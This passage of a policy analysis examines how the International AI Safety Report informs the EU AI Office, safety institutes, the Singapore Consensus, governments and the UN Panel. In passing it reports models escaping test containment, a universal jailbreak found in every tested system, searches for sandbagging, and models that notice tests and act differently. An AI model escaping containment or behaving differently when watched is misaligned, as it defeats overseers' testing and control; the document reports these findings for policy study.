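The panel contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a European Commission notice of 25 November, summarizes the questions. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. Only the companies can answer these questions. The Report might have helped someone frame them, but the Commission doesn't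 mention it.

The investigation also raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. Euronews points out that the law is unclear on this, and the Report can't settle it. Many of the Act's duties concern models on the market, while these agents were in training or being tested. The Code is broader, because signatories accept that they should also assess risks during development. They also promise an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Whether the Commission could penalise a company for such an incident is a question for lawyers and perhaps the courts.

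At the November meeting, the panel began planning work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and wider social risks, weapons, and loss of control. These topics follow the Code's four specified risks quite closely. The Report's section on jobs has no obvious place in the plan, though the work on social risks may cover the subject.

The panel's strongest formal tool is a *qualified alert*, which warns the AI Office that a model may pose a concrete risk in the EU or may qualify as a model with systemic risk. An alert needs at least a simple majority, or 31 votes on a panel of 60, according to the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Twenty members can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider.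 The ten members with links to the 2026 edition are too few to issue an alert or ask for such a request on their own.

No public alert or information request appears to cite the Report, and the Commission doesn't mention it on its page about the panel or in its notice of the November meeting. This is limited evidence that the Report isn't used, because much enforcement is confidential and the panel is less than six months old. An alert would also need facts about a particular model. The Report reviews the whole field, so it could supply background for the panel's reasoning but couldn't show that one company's model had a dangerous ability.

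### Should the Report inform legal duties?

The case for a common baseline of evidence is stronger when the AI Office is involved than among developers alone. If the Office asked every provider to respond to the Report's findings, a legal duty would back the request, which would not be true of a voluntary agreement.

The precautionary principle makes a shared account of the evidence even more valuable, because someone has to judge where the evidence is insufficient. A company has an interest in saying that it knows enough to go ahead, and a regulator may be tempted to exaggerate the uncertainty. The International AI Safety Report is written by people with less at stake in any single decision, and it records gaps in the research as well as findings.

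The scientific panel could use such an account too. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, criticised the panel's membership rules in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* before the Commission chose anyone. He objected that every member state would get at least one expert and that 80% of the seats would go to people from the EU and its close partners. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each provide a specialist in the most advanced models, and wanted more people with experience of testing them. The final list includes several people with that experience, including Hobbhahn and Gleave. Members from other fields could use the Report to learn quickly what is and isn't in dispute, though it would be a poor substitute for having tested a model.

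One argument against giving the Report a legal role is that its writers don't answer to the EU, and the EU's nominee can't veto anything in it. A company facing a penalty partly because of one of the Report's findings would have no formal way to get the finding corrected. But this is true of any scientific paper that a regulator cites. The AI Office would still have to defend its decision, and a court could review whether the evidence supported it.

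A legal role could also distort the Report. Developers review its drafts, and they would have far more reason to fight over the wording of a sentence if that sentence could oblige them to run more tests. The writers might also start choosing words for their legal consequences instead of their accuracy. Before relying on the text, the AI Office could reasonably ask the writers to publish the developers' comments and their own replies.

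A separate problem is that overlapping membership can make sources look more independent than they are. If the AI Office defended a requirement in the Code by citing the Report, and the scientific panel then agreed, an outsider might count three independent sources, although Bengio would have had a part in each. Panel members must publish declarations of interest, and the rules described by artificialintelligenceact.eu exclude people with conflicts involving AI providers. Those rules target commercial ties and do little about experts who review their own earlier work. The Office could mostly solve this by citing the underlying studies alongside the Report.

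Any endorsement would have limited value because a signatory may have to update its Model Report every six months, more often than full editions of the Report appear. If an endorsement had treated the 2026 edition as current, companies would have been told in July that AI systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control.

The AI Office should still endorse the Report, but only as something signatories take into account when they identify risks and gather evidence. A company could then disagree with a finding or replace it with newer evidence, as long as it explained this in its Model Report. The Office should not use the Report to decide whether a risk is acceptable, because that depends on how much danger the EU is willing to tolerate. The existing clause in Measure 2.1 would allow this without changing the Code or the Act.

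## How safety institutes, governments and the UN use the report

Safety institutes need the Report less than most readers do because they can test AI models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute is the best example. It provides most of the Report's secretariat and produces some of the evidence the Report cites, but its main publication on the state of AI relies almost entirely on the institute's own tests.

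### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025, nearly seven weeks before the Report's 2026 edition. The two cover similar topics, but the Report is meant to be roughly a comprehensive literature review, and the institute warns readers not to treat its own publication as one.

| | Report, 2026 edition | Frontier AI Trends Report |
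|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Published studies, with some forecasts and scenarios | The institute's own tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023 |
| Purpose | To help policymakers who face the evidence dilemma | To show governments, industry and the public how capabilities are changing |
| Newest evidence | Published before December 2025 | Models released up to October 2025 |
| Companies and models | Often named | Mostly anonymous |
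| Frequency | Yearly so far, with two key updates in 2025 | "Regular editions" planned, with no dates |

The two are most useful together on biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues found it uncertain how much AI helps novices. The institute measured one step and found that people without expertise who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. That is less than 4.7 times the chance of success. For example, if 10 in 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, about 34 in 100 would succeed with AI. The institute's margin of error would put that number between 24 and 47.

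That is a large effect, but writing a protocol is only one stage of a weapons project. The institute also reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a chatbot's help, but it does not give the numbers. An official could fairly conclude that AI removes some obstacles for novices, but not that it removes enough for them to complete a weapons project.

The institute's testers found a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that gets past safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tried. This took an expert 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The Second Key Update gave the attackers' success rate after ten attempts, which shows a company how often its defences fail. The institute's measure adds how skilled and patient the attacker has to be.

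The institute also looked for sandbagging in more than 2,700 records of its past tests. It found no model that reasoned openly about doing badly on purpose, although a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently. This makes the Report's finding about models that recognise tests somewhat less alarming, at least for the models of 2025. But the automated monitor could only catch what the models wrote down.

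The institute's Trends Report does not list the International AI Safety Report among its 32 references. The institute was presenting its own data and could cite other people's studies directly, so it had little reason to cite the Report. The Trends Report came out after the evidence cut-off for the Report's 2026 edition, so that edition could draw only on the institute's earlier work.

The two publications still share some evidence. Both use METR's study of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Both report that filtering training data can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, and they seem to rely on the same paper. Researchers from the institute wrote that paper with Stephen Casper, a member of the Report's writing group. Kobi Hackenburg, the lead author of the institute's study on political persuasion, informally reviewed the 2026 edition. An official who finds the same claim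 in both publications should check whether they cite the same source before treating them as independent evidence.

Because the institute doesn't name most of the models it tests, outsiders can't check its results or tell which company has the weak safeguards. A government might accept that from its own testers, but it is a bigger drawback for an international review, whose readers include governments without access to the tests.

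The UK government expects to rely on its AI Security Institute for British policy. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the institute's findings will inform policy decisions and guide work with developers, and that its tests will feed into daily contact with AI companies and national security partners. The factsheet does not mention the International AI Safety Report, which the same government commissions. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a post of 12 October, the institute likewise bases its plans for new technical practices on three years of its own testing and research. British officials may well read the Report too, but they do not publicly give it a role in these decisions.

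### Other institutes and their network

The UK institute belongs to a network of similar bodies, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. All except the US have a nominee on the Report's 2026 panel, so the network's members almost certainly know about the Report.

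The safety institutes' joint work is mostly about how to test models, and their network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute published a post by the network about points of consensus and open questions in AI evaluations on 12 February 2026, nine days after the report's 2026 edition came out. The post's subject is close to the evaluation gap described in the report, but institutes that run tests would have met that problem without reading the report.

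Two exercises from Asia show how this work can inform the Report rather than draw on it. Singapore AISI's web page *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, about the research agenda of that name, also summarises a joint test with the Korean institute. The testers gave AI agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and checked whether they leaked private data. Agents sometimes completed the task correctly but still mishandled the data, which a company would miss if it scored only the finished work.

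In the second exercise, participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and in regional languages. They found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages. This is practical evidence for Bengio and colleagues' earlier warning that safeguards may fail on inputs unlike those used in safety training. The summaries of the two exercises don't mention the Report, but a future edition could cite both.

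The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is apparently the body that the British institute now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It remains one of the British institute's technical partners, even though the US government no longer backs the Report. Cooperation on testing may have survived this disagreement because a government can share test methods without endorsing anyone's conclusions.

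### The Singapore Consensus

The best-documented use of the International AI Safety Report is in a research agenda. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on which problems in AI safety most need research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) states that the resulting agenda "builds on" the Report.

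Song and colleagues took their research proposals from the Report and 13 other sources, including the UK institute's agenda. They also adopted the Report's definition of general-purpose AI and linked their chapter on risk assessment to the matching section of the Report. They credited the 2025 edition with inspiring their defence-in-depth model, which sorts research into assessing risks, developing safer systems, and controlling systems after deployment.

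Song and colleagues also described the Report as "backed by 33 governments", but three of those 33 were international organisations. Although the mistake is common, it is more surprising here because Bengio helped to plan their document.

A second meeting, in May 2026, led to an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which describes itself as an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report. The Consensus proposes what researchers should study next, given the gaps in knowledge that the Report identifies.

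| Finding or gap in the Report's 2026 edition | Priority in the 2026 Consensus |
|---|---|
| It is uncertain how far AI helps novices make biological weapons | Uplift studies, with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk |
| Models more often recognise that someone is testing them | Tests that still work when a model knows it is a test |
| Anyone can download open-weight models and weaken their safeguards | Trying to retrain a model for harm before its release; filtering training data |
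| Long-term studies of AI companions are lacking | Trials of effects on mental health, with a gradual rollout as for new medicines |

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues directly cite the 2026 edition on models that recognise tests, and then set a research priority. This is closer to relying on the Report than anything developers or the EU AI Office have published. It still falls a little short of reliance, because they also cite newer evidence from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models. Apollo had concluded that its tests of one Claude model could not show whether the model was really well behaved, because it so often remarked that it was being tested. They would probably have set the same priority without the Report.

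The update also now has a separate chapter on *societal resilience*, which means preparing hospitals, networks and other systems for harm that isn't prevented. The Report had done the same three months before the meeting. It may have influenced the update, but the stated reason for the change is the growing number of incidents.

The update still links its chapter on risk assessment to section 3.3 of the Report, which covered that subject in the 2025 edition but covers technical safeguards in the 2026 edition. It seems that nobody updated the section number.

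By July 2026, parts of the Consensus were also more alarming than the Report. The Consensus said that a major biological attack with the help of AI "may be possible within months or years", and that new models had increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. An institute planning its tests in autumn 2026 would have done better to start from the Consensus, although a two-day conference and rounds of written comments are a lighter review than a full edition of the Report gets.

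Many of the same people worked on the Consensus and the Report. Besides Bengio, three of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee (Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang) were senior advisers to the Report. Two of the three lead writers, Casper and Sören Mindermann, had also worked on it. The Consensus therefore shows that the Report is useful to its own community, which is weaker evidence of influence than use by outsiders would be.

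The agenda doesn't commit the institutes to anything either. Staff from the British, French, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean institutes contributed in 2025, as did someone from the EU AI Office, but they all did so as individuals. Nobody from the US centre is on the contributor list for either year. Showing that the agenda matters to an institute would require a grant or test programme that the institute itself attributes to the agenda.

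### Governments and legislators

Australia's government gives the Report more official publicity than most governments do. Its industry department has separate web pages for the two key updates and the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues. On the page for the 2026 edition, which it misdates to February 2025, the department says that the Report makes no specific policy recommendations. It then adds its own conclusion that uncertainty about progress up to 2030 "highlights a further need" for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt appropriate risk management.

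The department's inference is reasonable, but someone who reads only its page could easily mistake it for one of the Report's findings. The department cites the Report but doesn't name any Australian rule or programme that follows from it.

After California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics for advice on regulating the most capable models. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, cites the Report's 2025 edition and uses its three categories of risk. Two of the main writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, later joined the writing group for the 2026 edition. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California group, reviewed that edition informally.

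In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. In the law's opening findings, the legislature credits the California group with sound principles for AI policy but does not name the International AI Safety Report. The Report may therefore have influenced the law indirectly, as one of many sources that the group used.

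The Report probably made little difference to what SB 53 requires. Casper and colleagues had already proposed similar rules, several companies had voluntarily published frameworks, and the California study contained its own well-developed views on transparency. To show that the bill relied on the Report, someone would have to find a legislator or adviser who changed a provision because of one of the Report's findings.

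The summit texts make little use of the Report, even though it exists to inform the summits. Ministers referred to the interim report in their joint statement at Seoul in May 2024. The main statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 praises the work done at Bletchley and Seoul but does not name the Report, although the first full edition had come out less than two weeks earlier. Neither the UK, which had commissioned the Report, nor the US signed that statement.

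Expectations for the Delhi summit in February 2026 were higher. The British minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in his foreword that the summit would showcase the Report, and Ashwini Vaishnaw hoped it would help to shape national strategies. Bengio was more modest, telling Transformer that he did not expect treaties from the summit, but that countries can coordinate informally and such meetings help them do so. The summit's declaration was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, and nothing in it seems to depend on the Report. Any effect the Report had in Delhi was probably in unrecorded conversations.

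| Document | Date | Link to the Report | Grade of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | Refers to the interim report | Citation |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | None named | None shown |
| Singapore Consensus, first version | 2025 | Definition, structure and research proposals | Citation and acknowledged shared wording |
| California academics' report | June 2025 | Cites the 2025 edition; same three risk categories | Citation and shared wording |
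| SB 53 | September 2025 | Credits the California academics | Indirect at most |
| Frontier AI Trends Report | December 2025 | Some of the same sources | None shown |
| Australian web page | February 2026 | Summarises the 2026 edition | Citation |
| Singapore Consensus, update | July 2026 | Cites the 2026 edition on models that recognise tests | Citation, close to reliance |

### The UN Panel

Since 2026 the Report has shared its role with the UN Panel. The General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 and asked it for an annual report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 experts proposed by the Secretary-General to three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two can have the same nationality. One co-chair must be from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The co-chairs are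 Bengio, a Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finished a preliminary report in under five months and published it on 1 July 2026. Days later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that the General Assembly created at the same time as the panel. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

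The panel also describes an "evidence challenge" in which governments need science to make good rules for AI, but may lose the chance to prevent harm before the science is settled. The panel's summary covers only half of the evidence dilemma, because it mentions the danger of waiting but not the danger of acting too early. It therefore gives officials who know only the UN version a reason to act soon without warning them that they might act badly.

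Bengio's tone also differs. In the panel's press release, which Xinhua quoted, he said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", either by itself or through malicious users. Science can't give such a guarantee for many technologies, so the claim is weaker than it first appears, but a reader could easily mistake it for a prediction. The 2026 edition separates what is possible from what is likely more carefully.

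| | The Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Political backing from the countries at Bletchley; commissioned by the UK | A decision of the UN General Assembly |
| Scope | Eight emerging risks of general-purpose AI and their management | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in seven domains, including health, education, human rights and the environment |
| People | Over 100 experts, with writers chosen by the Chair | 40 members from all five UN regions |
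| Leadership | Bengio | Bengio and Ressa |
| Role of governments | 29 countries nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members and discuss the findings, but do not negotiate the text |
| Policy advice | No specific recommendations | Relevant to policy but not prescriptive |
| Publications | Yearly so far, with occasional key updates | An annual report, with thematic briefs in between |
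| Audience | AI summits and policymakers in general | The Global Dialogue and all UN member states |

### Two assessments or one?

The Report and the UN Panel are both worth keeping, mainly because they serve different countries. Only three African governments and four in the Americas have a nominee on the Report's panel. A minister in Ghana or Peru had no way to comment on the Report, but can question the UN Panel's co-chairs through the General Assembly. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the panel's science is "drawn from every region, and available to every government". For countries that use AI but don't build it, this access matters more than an extra chapter on safeguards.

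The UN Panel also covers much of what the Report dropped when it narrowed its scope, including the environment and human rights, and it looks at benefits. The narrower scope means the Report can go into more detail. The 2026 edition has long sections on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which the Panel's 40 members will have less time for because they must also assess farming, schools and culture. Countries with a safety institute need that detail, but a country deciding whether to buy AI tutors for its schools needs the Panel's wider coverage.

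Having two assessments also means governments would still have one if the UK stopped paying for the Report or if disputes among member states slowed the UN Panel down.

Duplication mostly burdens a small group of experts. The two bodies overlap on jobs, security, reliability and human autonomy, and few people can judge a study of AI-assisted hacking. Summarizing the same study a second time takes these experts away from their own research. Smaller governments may also lack the staff to read both bodies' reports.

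The more serious problem could be that the Report and the UN Panel become rival authorities. The two already define loss of control differently, so a company could choose the definition under which its incident doesn't count. A government could likewise cite the Report to warn against hasty rules and the UN Panel to justify urgent ones. Bengio's role in both makes them less likely to contradict each other openly, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

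A sensible remedy would be for each body to explain where and why it differs from the other. The UN Panel could also refer to the Report for technical detail on frontier risks instead of reviewing the same studies again, which would free its members to cover subjects the Report leaves out. It would also help if different people chaired the two assessments.

The United States currently backs neither body. American officials object to the UN's role on principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to gain central control of AI. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members five months later, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

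The panel's defenders can reply that it has no power to control anything, since its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. But the American worry has some basis, because the UN's climate panel also only reviews science, and governments later negotiated treaties that drew on its findings. Someone who opposes an AI treaty therefore has a reason to oppose a scientific body whose findings might help lead to one.

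US officials are slightly more likely to listen to the Report than to the UN's assessment. American companies review its drafts, many of its writers work at American universities, and it doesn't belong to an organisation that could pass a resolution. A US official could use its findings on cyberattacks without accepting any role for the UN. Merging the two assessments would end that possibility, which is a good argument against a merger.

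### What comes next

The Report appears to have no publicly announced permanent home or date for its third edition. Work on it has evidently continued. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers of the 2026 edition, described himself there as independent, but the Singapore Consensus's contributor list in July gave his affiliation as the International AI Safety Report.

Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, which would be a natural occasion for a new edition of the Report. The UN Panel's next annual report is meant for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. If the Report keeps to its yearly schedule, governments will receive two assessments from Bengio within a few months, and diplomats preparing for both meetings will have to decide which to include in their ministers' briefings.
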